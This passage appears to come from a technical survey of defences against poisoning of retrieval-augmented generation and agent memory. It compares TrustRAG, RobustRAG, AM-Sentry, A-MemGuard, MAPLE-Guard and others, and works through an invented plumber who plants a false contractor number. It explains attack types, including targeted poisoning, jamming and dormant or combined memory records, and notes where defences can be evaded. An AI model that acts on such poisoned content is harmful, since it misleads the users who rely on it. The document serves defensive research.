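The defences mentioned so far act at different points between the attacker's text and the system's output. The operator of the residents' assistant could check wiki edits before indexing them, change how the retriever ranks pages, compare the pages it returns, change how the model reads them, or screen the messages between agents. An early check protects every later query, but it has to judge a text without knowing which question will retrieve it. Later checks can take the question into account, but they add work to every query.

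| Where the defence acts | Example | What it relies on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to the corpus | Index only documents from approved sources | Nobody can forge a source or misuse an approved account | Useful documents from other sources are missing |
| Writing to memory | A model judges each note before the agent saves it | The harm is visible in that one note | Extra model calls and some lost notes |
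| Ranking | Limit the length of passage vectors | The poison ranks well because its vector is long | Slightly less accurate retrieval |
| The retrieved set | Discard passages that are suspiciously alike | The attacker planted several similar passages | Extra processing, some honest passages lost |
| Generation | Answer from each passage separately, then vote | Several honest passages each contain the answer | One model call per passage |
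| Messages | Score each agent's messages and drop the worst | Bad messages resemble those the scorer learned from | A scorer running beside every agent |

### Changing the corpus or the ranking

A source check compares the record of who supplied each document with a list of approved suppliers and excludes documents from anyone else. Such a check excluded every injected document in the construction-rules system described earlier. It would do little to protect the residents' wiki, where the plumber could make his edit through an ordinary resident's account.

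The operator can also add texts with correct answers to the corpus. When Zhang and colleagues did this in RAG Security Bench, it weakened jamming and cut the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions from 62% to 11%, and that of AgentPoison, which they used to cause refusals, from 99% to 5%. The success rate of one version of CorruptRAG fell less, from 88% to 50%. The operator has to know in advance which questions matter and what the right answers are, which is feasible for a contractor's phone number but not for everything residents might ask.

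A limit on vector length acts at the ranking step. The system computes each passage's vector, shortens it if it exceeds the limit, and then scores it against the query. This almost eliminated the 2023 gibberish attack on Contriever, but it should do much less against PoisonedRAG, whose passages contain a copy of the question, so their vectors point in roughly the same direction as the query's, whatever their length.

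### TrustRAG: clustering, then the model's own knowledge

TrustRAG acts on passages after the retriever returns them. It divides their vectors into two clusters and discards passages that are unusually similar to each other, since an attacker who plants five texts for one question usually produces near-copies. The model then writes out relevant information from its training and compares it with the remaining passages. It sorts the information into groups that agree or conflict, and answers from the group it rates most reliable. This takes several extra model calls per query.

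A single poisoned passage has no near-copies, so the clustering step cannot detect it. This fits the comparison by Zhurekbay and colleagues, where TrustRAG barely reduced the success of one-text PoisonedRAG. Clustering can also remove honest passages if the wiki repeats the same paragraph on several pages. The second step helps only if the model can already answer correctly without retrieval, so it does not help with private facts such as the name of the building's contractor.

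### RobustRAG: separate answers, then a vote

RobustRAG, from Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, stops a poisoned passage from influencing how the model reads the others. The version for short answers has four steps:

1. The system splits the retrieved passages into groups, by default one passage per group.
2. The model answers the question from each group separately, or replies that it doesn't know.
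3. The system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within one answer doesn't add to its count.
4. The model answers the question again from an alphabetical list of the keywords with enough votes. It doesn't see the passages at this step.

Voting on keywords instead of whole answers lets the system combine answers that say the same thing in different words. A second version, for longer texts, votes on each token as the model generates it. The model computes the probability of each possible next token from each passage separately, and the system adds up these probabilities for each token. A probability can't exceed 1, so one poisoned passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

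### A guarantee for ten passages

Suppose, using invented counts, that the assistant retrieves ten passages for the boiler question and accepts a keyword if at least three answers contain it. The building's contractor is called Hale and the rival Pike. The plumber inserts one passage at any rank, which pushes out the lowest-ranked honest passage and leaves nine honest ones.

| Keyword | Votes from the nine honest passages | Possible votes under attack | On the final list? |
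|---|---|---|---|
| Hale | 6 | 6 or 7 | Always |
| Caretaker | 2 | 2 or 3 | The attacker decides |
| Helpline | 1 | 1 or 2 | Never |
| Pike | 0 | 0 or 1 | Never |

The plumber can write anything in his passage, but he can add at most one vote to each keyword and can't remove any. The final list is therefore either "Hale" or "caretaker, Hale". A tester runs the last step on both lists. If both answers name Hale, the system will answer correctly whatever the poisoned passage contains. If the second list makes the model answer "ask the caretaker", the question gets no certificate.

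In general, let $c_w$ be the number of votes for keyword $w$ from the remaining honest passages, $k'$ the number of poisoned passages and $\mu$ the threshold. Under attack the count lies between $c_w$ and $c_w+k'$, so

$$
\begin{aligned}
c_w \ge \mu &: \quad w \text{ is always on the list},\\
c_w < \mu-k' &: \quad w \text{ is never on the list},\\
\mu-k' \le c_w < \mu &: \quad \text{the attacker decides}.
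\end{aligned}
$$

If $m$ keywords fall in the last group, there are $2^m$ possible lists, and the certified score is the lowest score among the answers these lists produce. Xiang and colleagues treat the certificate as failed when $m$ exceeds 15, because checking every list would take too much computation.

An invented word gets on the list once the number of poisoned passages reaches the threshold ($k' \ge \mu$). In the example, two poisoned passages can't get "Pike" accepted, but three can, and the attacker can then add any word. Raising the threshold would stop this, but more unpoisoned passages would have to support the same answer before it was accepted.

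The published rule also adjusts the threshold to a fifth of the number of answers that aren't "I don't know", up to a maximum of three. If five or fewer passages produce an answer, one vote is enough, and a single poisoned passage can get its word accepted. The certificate calculation accounts for the attacker's influence on this threshold by repeating the check with and without an answer from each poisoned passage.

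### How much the certificate covers

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each dataset, using ten passages from Google Search, one of which was poisoned. The table gives accuracy for keyword voting with Mistral 7B. RealtimeQA contains questions about recent news.

| Measure | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, no attack | 71% | 61% |
| No defence, PoisonedRAG | 16% | 41% |
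| RobustRAG, PoisonedRAG | 72% | 64% |
| RobustRAG, certified for any attack | 38% | 26% |

RobustRAG did as well under PoisonedRAG as without an attack, but that attack isn't designed to exploit the vote. The certificate guarantees at least 38% accuracy on RealtimeQA, even against an attacker who knows the whole system and plans around the defence. Queries took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long with the defence, rather than ten times as long, because each call reads only one passage.

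The certificate assumes that few passages are poisoned. With five of the ten passages poisoned, certified accuracy was zero. In the standard PoisonedRAG test, the attacker's texts can fill the whole context, so no vote among the retrieved passages can recover the right answer. RobustRAG doesn't limit how many poisoned passages the retriever returns, and Xiang and colleagues recommend combining it with a defence that does.

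A certificate can also be impossible when too few of the honest passages are relevant, which is common on Natural Questions. Questions that need facts from several passages are another problem, because the model never sees those passages together. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer.

The certified figure also describes a test set. Calculating it requires the clean passages and the correct answer, so an operator can't compute it for a live question. A response counts as correct if it contains the reference answer, so a certified response could still include a false statement. If the clean passages are out of date, the vote will return the old answer.

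### Targeted, refusal and trigger attacks

In RAG Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues test seven defences against 13 attacks and sort the defences into three groups. Some change the prompt or the retrieval procedure, some try to detect and remove poisoned texts, and hybrid defences, such as TrustRAG, do both. Changes to the prompt or procedure worked well against refusal attacks but gave limited protection against attacks that plant a chosen answer. Detection made little difference to most attacks. Hybrid defences did best but stopped only part of the poisoning.

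The benchmark's trigger attacks all try to cause refusals. Two of them are poor tests of a defence because they had little success even without one. Phantom succeeded in 0% of cases on all five original datasets, and BadRAG in 0–35%. AgentPoison succeeded in 99–100% of cases on four of the five, so a defence has much more to prevent.

The benchmark's refusal attacks are the three methods from the 2024 jamming study. Changes to the procedure, such as rewording the query, have much less effect on newer blockers, which read naturally and contain no instruction. Hybrid defences no longer look like the best choice against a single poisoned document. In a later comparison by Zhurekbay and colleagues, RobustRAG reduced the success of all four single-document attacks much further than TrustRAG did.

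### Screening what goes into memory

Prompt injection and memory poisoning both arrive in text from outside, so a detector built for the first might also protect an agent's memory from the second. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on MPBench. For each detector as supplied, the table gives the share of attacks it flagged and the share of clean inputs it wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Commands and repetition | False facts, precedents and procedures | Clean inputs |
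|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model as the guard, was the best of the four but missed more than half of the attacks that look like ordinary content. DataFilter flagged clean inputs more often than attacks. Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory attacks did not meaningfully improve PromptArmor, but it improved CommandSans considerably, cutting its false-positive rate from 45.0% to 8.7% and raising its overall detection rate from 52% to 61%. Dash and colleagues nevertheless conclude that these changes brought no meaningful improvement.

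Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found the same weakness with poisoned emails and calendar invitations. PromptArmor, running on a GPT model, detected 85% of the emails and invitations that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests.

Their own defence, AM-Sentry, judges whether a note is safe to keep instead of looking for an injection. Its middle setting has a language model score each candidate note from 0 to 1 for usefulness $u$, reliability $r$, origin $o$ (1 for the user, 0.2 for an untrusted email) and type $t$ (1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact details). Fixed rules then save the note only if

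$$0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 \quad\text{and}\quad t(1-o) < 0.6.$$

Suppose the plumber emails the assistant an instruction always to call him. The second quantity is $1\times(1-0.2)=0.8$, so AM-Sentry rejects the note. If he instead sends the same phone number as the contractor's new contact details, the second quantity is only $0.1\times0.8=0.08$. With the maximum score for usefulness and zero for reliability, the first quantity is 0.6, so AM-Sentry admits the false number. These rules are much better at stopping instructions than false facts, which may be one reason the middle setting still admitted at least 70% of the descriptive poison on the GPT and Gemini models.

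AM-Sentry's strictest setting uses a seven-point checklist and rejects any note that looks likely to change the agent's behaviour harmfully. A second model then checks whether the note has manipulated the first judge. AM-Sentry can also screen each note again at retrieval, dropping irrelevant notes, instructions from untrusted sources, unverifiable outside claims and anything that contradicts trusted information.

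Without a defence, the five agent designs saved the poison in about 98% of cases and acted on it in about 60%. With GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strictest setting admitted 15% of the poison on average, and adding the retrieval screen cut the attack's overall success rate to below 12%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the strictest setting admitted 77%, but adding the screen cut the attack's success rate to 20%. For one agent, A-Mem, answer quality fell by at most 0.04 on the F1 scale.

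Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and didn't test the defence against an attacker who knew the rules. The origin score is an obvious target. For example, the "summarise with AI" buttons that Microsoft found put the attacker's request into the user's own message, so the request would score 1 for origin and the second quantity would be zero for any type of note.

### Harm that no single record contains

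A check applied when notes are written to memory examines them one at a time. *MemPoison*, a benchmark by Gao and colleagues, tests the limits of such checks with 1,227 cases covering three kinds of poison. A direct record is harmful by itself, such as a note that gives the rival's phone number as the contractor's. A combined attack spreads the claim over several notes that each look harmless. For example, an attacker might write one note that the building has a second heating firm, another that this firm is now preferred, and a third with its phone number. A dormant record has no effect until a particular task comes up.

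The table shows how often the agent's later response followed the poison, averaged over ten models. The consistency check examines each record before it is saved, and source weighting favours reliable sources at retrieval.

| Defence | Direct | Combined | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check on writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Source weighting at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
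| Anomaly filter | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| All three together | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

According to the benchmark, write-time checks suppress direct corruption but do not reliably stop combined and dormant records. The consistency check did help against dormant records, cutting their attack success rate by 49 points, more than it did for direct records. But it left roughly 40% of the original success rate for combined and dormant records, compared with about a tenth for direct ones.

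Source weighting barely affected direct or dormant records but did better than the consistency check against combined records. A combined attack usually needs several notes to be retrieved together, so keeping one out of the results can be enough to stop the attack. Clean accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.4% in every row. A standard perplexity filter was much worse, lowering clean accuracy to 61% while the poison still succeeded in 59% of cases.

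*A-MemGuard* tries to catch such records by comparing memories when the agent uses them. The agent retrieves several related memories, works out what action each one leads to, and flags any whose reasoning conflicts with the rest. When it detects a failure, it stores a lesson in a separate memory and checks that memory before later actions to avoid repeating the mistake. The paper reports that this cut attack success by over 95% with little loss of usefulness.

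The comparison depends on related memories that are mostly clean. In the MemoryGraft test, clean records made up just over half of those the agent retrieved. Torres and colleagues also argue that the method doesn't suit memories of facts. A stored phone number, unlike a record of how the agent handled a repair, contains no reasoning to compare.

### Messages and shared memory

*SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) gives every agent its own detector for messages from other agents. After each round of debate, the detector takes the question, a summary of the discussion and each neighbour's message, and assigns each message a credit score. The agent ranks its neighbours by score and stops using messages from the lowest few. The detector is trained on pairs of good and bad responses from recorded debates, so it learns which of two messages is more credible rather than applying a fixed standard of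 truth.

Reported detection of malicious agents was almost perfect within two rounds. The system regained about 80% of its accuracy after the first round of exclusions and about 95% after the second. Running a detector in every agent avoids a single point of failure but multiplies the computation required. A rule that always excludes the lowest-ranked agents would exclude honest ones when there is no attacker, so a fair test must also measure accuracy in debates without one.

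The training data came from three known types of attack, including the persuasion attack of 2024. A detector trained on this data may do less well against an attacker trained to persuade, since in the 2026 study of a trained insider, message defences restored only part of the honest agents' accuracy.

Message filters don't catch poison that one agent saves and another retrieves days later. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places four gates on that route. They control whether an agent may save a note, whether a later query may retrieve it, whether it may move from private to shared memory, and whether another agent may use it. Fixed rules compute a risk score from eight signals, including the note's source, the agents it has passed through and any instructions about what to answer. A score of 0.48 blocks retrieval, but 0.34 is enough to block sharing, so an agent may keep using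 a note that it isn't allowed to share.

This design allows a direct test of whether the location of a defence matters. Xiong and colleagues compared all four gates with the retrieval gate alone, using the same risk scores, in a test where agents choose actions in simulated apps. With a Gemma model, using all four gates instead of the retrieval gate alone raised the rate of successful defence from 65.0% to 88.4% and reduced the success rate of attacks through retrieved poison from 21.6% to 0.1%.

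Both versions had information that a deployed system might lack. After each task, the guard adjusted its trust in the notes involved according to whether the benchmark marked the answer correct. The residents' assistant would get such feedback only when someone rang the number and complained, and other agents might already have used the note by then. In another test, on commonsense questions, some of the initial risk data came from the roles that the researchers had assigned to the attackers.

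## How much influence is left after a defence?

An attack success rate measured with a defence on can include answers that the poison didn't cause. RobustRAG's remaining 18–20% probably includes some. A defence can also improve or worsen answers unrelated to the attack.

### Four runs of the same question

Dahal and Xiong deal with both problems in *Prevented is Not Protected* by running every query four times, with clean and with poisoned documents, each with the defence off and on. The question, the attacker's target answer, the model and its settings stay the same across the four runs. In the table, $r$ is the share of queries with a target-positive answer.

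| Documents | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | $r_{c0}$ | $r_{c1}$ |
| Poisoned | $r_{p0}$ | $r_{p1}$ |

Because the same queries appear in all four cells, a tester can follow each one. Prevention $P$ is the share of all queries whose answer under poisoning is target-positive without the defence but not with it. Introduction $J$ is the share that change the other way, so that the attacker's answer appears only when the defence is on. The net reduction $N$ and the clean-target change $H$ are

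$$N = P - J = r_{p0} - r_{p1}, \qquad H = r_{c1} - r_{c0}.$$

Residual influence is the difference that the poison still makes with the defence on:

$$\text{residual influence} = r_{p1} - r_{c1}.$$

Without the defence, the poison's influence is $r_{p0} - r_{c0}$. Subtracting the residual influence from this gives a contrast that Dahal and Xiong call $\Gamma$:

$$\Gamma = (r_{p0} - r_{c0}) - (r_{p1} - r_{c1}) = N + H.$$

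Influence can therefore fall because the defended system gives the attacker's answer less often under attack ($N$ is positive). It can also fall without protecting anyone, because the system gives that answer more often when there is no attack ($H$ is positive).

### Sixty before and sixty after

Dahal and Xiong tested PoisonedRAG passages against defences including TrustRAG. They used 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with five retrieved passages and Llama 3 8B as the model. The table shows the results for the 100 HotpotQA questions with one poisoned passage per question, using string matching to identify target-positive answers.

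| Poisoned documents | Target-positive with TrustRAG | Not target-positive with TrustRAG | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-positive without it | 40 | 20 (prevented) | 60 |
| Not target-positive without it | 20 (introduced) | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

TrustRAG left the number of target-positive answers on poisoned documents at 60 and raised the number on clean documents from 17 to 29. So $N = 0$ and $H = 12$, and the poison's influence falls from $60 - 17 = 43$ points to $60 - 29 = 31$. This fall of more than a quarter comes entirely from the change on clean documents, and a user of the poisoned system sees the attacker's answer as often with TrustRAG as without it.

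A count of prevented attacks would also be misleading, because it would show only that TrustRAG stopped 20 of 60. Comparing attack success rates (ASR) would avoid this problem, since the rate was 60% both before and after the defence. ASR omits less in this case than the paper's subtitle, *What Attack Success Rate Hides about RAG*, suggests, but it doesn't show the 40 answers that changed or the increase on clean documents.

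Part of that increase probably comes from the length of TrustRAG's answers, since a long answer is more likely to contain any given name. On a separate set of clean questions, its answers had a median length of about 170 words.

The other two defences were KeywordAgg, adapted from RobustRAG's keyword vote, and a prompt that tells the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. The first three columns of numbers show the number of target-positive answers out of 100.

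| Dataset and defence | Clean | One poisoned passage | Five poisoned passages | Influence of one / five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, none | 17 | 60 | 96 | 43 / 79 |
| HotpotQA, KeywordAgg | 7 | 60 | 91 | 53 / 84 |
| HotpotQA, cautious prompt | 4 | 72 | 94 | 68 / 90 |
| HotpotQA, TrustRAG | 29 | 60 | 32 | 31 / 3 |
| Natural Questions, none | 2 | 64 | 92 | 62 / 90 |
| Natural Questions, KeywordAgg | 3 | 42 | 82 | 39 / 79 |
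| Natural Questions, cautious prompt | 1 | 70 | 92 | 69 / 91 |
| Natural Questions, TrustRAG | 11 | 46 | 14 | 35 / 3 |

Residual influence is most informative for TrustRAG with five poisoned passages on HotpotQA, where the raw attack success rate overstates the effect of the poison. The defended system's rate is 32% with the poison and 29% without it, a difference of 3 percentage points. TrustRAG's filter is designed to detect similar passages like these five, and it removes almost all of their influence.

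With KeywordAgg and one poisoned passage on HotpotQA, residual influence rises from 43 to 53 points, although the system does no worse when poisoned. The increase comes entirely from fewer accidental matches on clean documents, which is an improvement. A reader therefore needs the rates with and without poisoning as well as the difference between them.

The zero net reduction for TrustRAG with one poisoned passage on HotpotQA is uncertain. The questions share their poisoned passages in groups of ten, so Dahal and Xiong resampled whole groups to get 95% intervals. These run from −12 to 13 for $N$, from 5 to 21 for $H$, and from 4 to 22 for $\Gamma$, so the true effect under attack could be a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. The intervals are rough because each dataset has only ten groups. The exact balance also depended on how the retriever encoded the passages. In two variants, TrustRAG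 prevented 21 target-positive answers each time, but introduced 10 in one and 12 in the other.

### Mentioning an answer and endorsing it

Suppose the residents' assistant replies that one page gives Pike's number, but that the building's contractor is Hale and the resident should ring him. A string match for "Pike" counts this as a successful attack. Defences that make a model discuss its sources produce more answers like this, so string matching can make these defences look less effective than they are.

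Dahal and Xiong had GPT-4o mini judge the same saved answers. They gave it the question, the attacker's target and the correct answer, but not the defence or documents used to produce the saved answer. It marked whether each answer endorsed the target, or marked the case as uncertain. The table gives the counts out of 100 for one poisoned passage.

| Defence | HotpotQA: string match | HotpotQA: endorsed (uncertain) | Natural Questions: string match | Natural Questions: endorsed (uncertain) |
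|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 (9) | 64 | 42 (11) |
| KeywordAgg | 60 | 34 (13) | 42 | 20 (13) |
| Cautious prompt | 72 | 61 (10) | 70 | 55 (13) |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 (10) | 46 | 7 (11) |

When influence is measured by string matching, TrustRAG does not reduce it on HotpotQA and comes second to KeywordAgg on Natural Questions. TrustRAG is clearly the best of the three defences on both datasets when influence is measured by judged endorsement. The cautious prompt increases influence under both measures, so a sceptical instruction can't be assumed to be harmless.

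TrustRAG still reduces endorsement of the target when the uncertain labels are counted against it. On HotpotQA, endorsement falls from 35 answers to 11 if the uncertain answers are left out. In the least favourable case, where none of the 9 uncertain answers without the defence endorsed the target and all 10 with it did, endorsement falls from 35 to 21.

People also read all 40 HotpotQA pairs in which TrustRAG had changed the string-match label. They confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14, the answer mentioned the target while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it. The net reduction is therefore 10 on these pairs, compared with 24 over all 100 questions by the judge's labels. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from answers that contain the target both times but endorse it only without the defence. String matching can't detect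 that change, so the review didn't include those answers. Errors in the judge's labels could also explain some of the difference.

To check the judge, people labelled 100 answers without knowing where they came from. The judge gave definite labels to 69 of the 95 answers with a defined target, and 64 of those labels matched the human ones. Its labels for the other 26 were uncertain. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, such as changed labels and answers with uncertain labels, so these rates don't estimate how often the judge errs on ordinary answers. Its labels for factual correctness were much less reliable, matching the human ones in 50 of 68 definite cases.

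The residual influence under this rule is unknown because Dahal and Xiong publish judged endorsement only for the poisoned runs. It can't exceed the endorsement rate in those runs, so it is at most 11 points for TrustRAG on HotpotQA, or 21 if every uncertain answer was an endorsement.

These results apply to adapted versions of the defences, which Dahal and Xiong rebuilt to share one model and one set of saved documents. Small choices in such an adaptation can change the results substantially. An early version of their software kept only the first line of each KeywordAgg response, which gave 23 target-positive answers on HotpotQA with one poisoned passage. With the full responses restored, the count was 60, although the poisoned documents and the defence were the same. The truncated answers had made the defence look very effective.

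### A refusal is not a free success

Refusals usually count as failed attacks, but according to *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, none of the papers it reviews reports the share of refusals. Some report accuracy on clean and poisoned documents, which reflects refusals only indirectly.

The defence's drawback is easiest to see by comparing all four runs. In this invented example, the operator of the residents' assistant adds a detector that makes the assistant decline to answer whenever a retrieved page looks suspicious. A tester then asks the assistant 100 questions about repairs.

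| Answer | Clean, off | Clean, on | Poisoned, off | Poisoned, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 76 | 30 | 28 |
| Rival's number | 1 | 1 | 55 | 2 |
| Other wrong answer | 9 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Refusal | 10 | 16 | 8 | 66 |

If the plumber wants residents to ring him, the defence works, cutting his poison's influence from 54 points to 1. But it replaces the false answers with refusals, and residents get slightly fewer correct answers under attack than before. For many uses a refusal is much better than a wrong number, though it doesn't help a resident find someone to fix a boiler.

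The plumber may instead only want the assistant to stop discussing his work. The tester measures this jamming attack with the same formulas, using a refusal as the target. Without the defence, the documents have no jamming effect (8 refusals, against 10 with clean documents). With the defence, they cause 50 more refusals than clean documents do. The plumber then only needs a page that the detector will flag, even if that page could not make the model refuse by itself.

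The detectors that Dahal and Xiong tested also make the system abstain when they flag the retrieved passages, so every attack they intercept leaves a question unanswered. It is unclear how many correct answers are lost with TrustRAG. On 200 other clean HotpotQA questions, the judge gave no clear verdict on 147 of TrustRAG's answers. The undefended system had answered 87 of the 200 correctly. With TrustRAG, 20 of those were still correct, 5 were no longer correct, and the judge gave no clear verdict on the other 62. TrustRAG may have kept anywhere from 20 to 82 of the correct answers.

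### Memory when the agent could manage without it

With memory, there is a further possibility to compare, since an agent can also run without any. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, put each question to an agent with no learned memory, with a clean memory and with a poisoned one. A question is eligible if the agent chooses the right action both with no memory and with the clean one. Write $B(M,q)$ for the agent's behaviour on question $q$ with memory $M$, $y_r$ for the right behaviour and $y_p$ for the attacker's. Then

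$$Q_{\text{elig}} = \{q : B(\emptyset,q) = y_r \text{ and } B(M_c,q) = y_r\}, \qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{|\{q \in Q_{\text{elig}} : B(M_p,q) = y_p\}|}{|Q_{\text{elig}}|}.$$

On eligible questions the clean agent never shows the attacker's behaviour, so without a defence this rate needs no further correction for accidental successes.

MemForm compares five attacks that differ in how the memory forms. In the first three, the attacker writes the stored text directly, supplies fabricated experiences, or supplies true experiences from a setting so narrow that the agent overgeneralises. The fourth changes which true experiences the agent keeps, and the fifth changes only the order in which it processes them. In the multiple-choice tests, the average success rate over the five methods ranged from 35.2% on Claude Sonnet 5 to 84.0% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Changing the order alone succeeded in 37–95% of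 cases, depending on the model, even though checking each record individually could not find anything false.

Pan and colleagues then added defences and kept the same set of eligible questions. When Task Shield, one of these defences, blocks a response, the attack fails, but a response blocked in a clean run counts as an error. If they had chosen the eligible questions again with each defence on, they would not have counted these errors. The table gives results for Claude Sonnet 5. "Clean errors" are eligible questions that the agent gets wrong with a clean memory and the defence on.

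| Defence | ASR, fabricated experiences | ASR, changed order | ASR, average of five methods | Clean errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 37.1% | 35.2% | 0.0% |
| Model judges each record | 20.4% | 19.2% | 32.3% | 0.6% |
| Task Shield: checks relevance to the task | 17.3% | 36.1% | 32.4% | 2.3% |
| A-MemGuard: looks for conflicting records | 30.7% | 14.2% | 33.4% | 5.2% |

A-MemGuard more than halves the success of changed-order attacks but makes fabricated experiences more effective. The 95% intervals for the success of fabricated experiences are 14–24% without the defence and 25–37% with it, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase. The defence may be removing honest records that disagree with the fabricated ones, because honest experiences can vary and an attacker can make the false ones consistent. Pan and colleagues counted A-MemGuard's interventions on DeepSeek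 V4 Flash, where it set aside 26.8% of records in clean histories and 16.2% in histories with fabricated experiences.

Some of the defended agent's failures would have occurred with a clean memory too. With A-MemGuard, the clean error rate was 5.2%. Even if all those errors matched the attacker's goal, subtracting them would leave an average residual influence of about 28 points. These figures are far from the reduction of over 95% reported in the original A-MemGuard paper, but Pan and colleagues had to adapt the method because their agent lacks the retrieval and planning steps it was designed for.

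Requiring the right behaviour without memory excludes many questions, which can change how models compare. When agents answered in their own words, only 57% of questions on average were eligible for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The attack succeeded on 65.0% of those, or 37.2% of all questions. For Qwen3.8 Flash, it succeeded on 61.9% of eligible questions and 42.1% of all questions, so the choice of denominator reverses the two models' order. The rule also excludes tasks for which memory is essential. The boiler question could never be eligible, because no model can give the number of the building's contractor without a note of it.

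### Memory that the agent needs

*Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (Zang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies questions of that kind. In its tests of existing systems, agents without memory answered correctly at most 1.5% of the time. The paper's framework, MemGauge, gives a clean agent the helpful information and a poisoned agent the same information plus the attacker's. It measures how often each agent answers correctly and how often the attacker succeeds. The rates of correct answers and attacker successes don't add up to 100%, because an answer can match neither the correct answer nor the attacker's target.

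MemGauge varies one stage at a time: what the agent writes to memory, how it manages stored notes, or how many it retrieves. Four memory systems have built-in management, such as reconciling or updating old notes. Their designers didn't necessarily intend it as a defence, but switching it on and off gives the four runs needed for correct answers.

| System | Correct when clean, off → on | Correct when poisoned, off → on | Correct answers lost to poison, off → on | ASR, off → on |
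|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 53.3% → 54.1% | 21.3% → 34.3% | 32.0 → 19.8 points | 32.6% → 17.6% |
| Hindsight | 56.3% → 52.4% | 16.5% → 24.0% | 39.8 → 28.4 points | 47.5% → 29.3% |
| LangMem | 52.8% → 52.3% | 15.8% → 32.5% | 37.0 → 19.8 points | 47.3% → 22.5% |
| A-MEM | 48.3% → 46.0% | 13.0% → 21.8% | 35.3 → 24.2 points | 40.3% → 29.7% |

Management reduced the attack success rate (ASR) in every system with little loss of clean accuracy, but poison still lowered each system's accuracy by 20 to 28 points. LangMem's ASR halved, yet the poisoned system was right less than a third of the time, which an operator who looked only at ASR might miss.

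When Zang, Cao and colleagues raised the number of retrieved notes from one to seven in LangMem, with management off, clean accuracy rose from 28.7% to 61.3%. Accuracy under attack fell from 22.5% to 14.7%, and the attack's success rate rose from 9.4% to 52.6%. Choosing the setting with the best clean accuracy would therefore leave an operator most exposed to a poisoned memory. Human labels agreed with the automatic judge in 91% of 400 cases, so judging errors alone can't explain changes of this size.

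### When the defence does the attacker's work

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) argues that tests of agent memory should measure how much of the memory's usefulness survives an attack. The test uses LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answer to each question in a long history of conversations, and Aegis, a memory system built by Karunanidhi's company. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short exchanges that state a false answer in ordinary words. These 360 memories made up 1.2% of the collection, and nobody tuned them against the retriever.

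Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%, which is $0.300/0.850 = 35\%$ of its original level. Aegis screens all new memories but rejected none of the 360 false ones, which contained no instructions. In a separate test, its screening caught 83% of indirect prompt injections.

The second line of defence is in the ranking. Aegis adds a bonus for memories from trusted channels to the score for similarity. Leaving out its other terms, the score of a memory $m$ for a query $q$ is

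$$w_s\,\mathrm{sim}(q,m) + w_t\,\tau(m),$$

where $\tau$ is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for an untrusted source. A trusted memory therefore stays ahead only if the untrusted one's advantage in similarity is less than $0.7\,w_t/w_s$. With the default weights ($w_t = 0.15$, $w_s = 0.60$), that margin is 0.175. The false memories repeated the wording of the questions and had an advantage of 0.32, so the defence did almost nothing. Karunanidhi then raised $w_t$ to 0.35 and lowered $w_s$ to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544.

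| Collection | Trust bonus off | Default weights | Raised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned; all genuine memories trusted | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| Poisoned; some irrelevant genuine memories untrusted | 31.7% | – | 70.0% |
| No poison; memories with the answer untrusted | 85.8% | – | 4.2% |

Taken alone, the first row suggests partial success. The second looks better, but the raised weights also made the agent's task easier by removing harmless memories irrelevant to the question. The third row tests the defence with no attacker. An untrusted memory now needs a similarity advantage of 0.544, and in a collection of about 250 exchanges per question, some trusted ones always scored close enough to displace it. The system therefore retrieved none of the memories that held the answers, and the agent abstained in 96.2% of cases.

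If the building's real contractor emails a new number, an assistant with these settings might save the email and never retrieve it. The boiler question would then go unanswered, as in a jamming attack, even though the plumber had done nothing. Karunanidhi's third collection is an extreme case because all its useful information is in untrusted sources, which is rare in real deployments. But the loss should be roughly proportional to the share of answers that come from untrusted sources, so if a tenth do, about a tenth of the questions go unanswered. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of the context that untrusted memories may fill, but hasn't built or tested this.

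Accuracy is a good replacement for ASR when measuring how useful a poisoned memory still is. But it doesn't distinguish false answers from abstentions, so without the separate count of abstentions, the 4.2% would suggest that the system gave mostly false answers. The study also covers only one system, and its attacker didn't adapt to the defence.

### What to report

The table lists the minimum a test of a defence needs. The last column gives the entries for TrustRAG on HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, though some are still missing.

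| Item | Minimum to report | TrustRAG on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Rate in all four runs | Clean 17% → 29%, poisoned 60% → 60% |
| Changed answers | Prevention and introduction separately | 20 points each |
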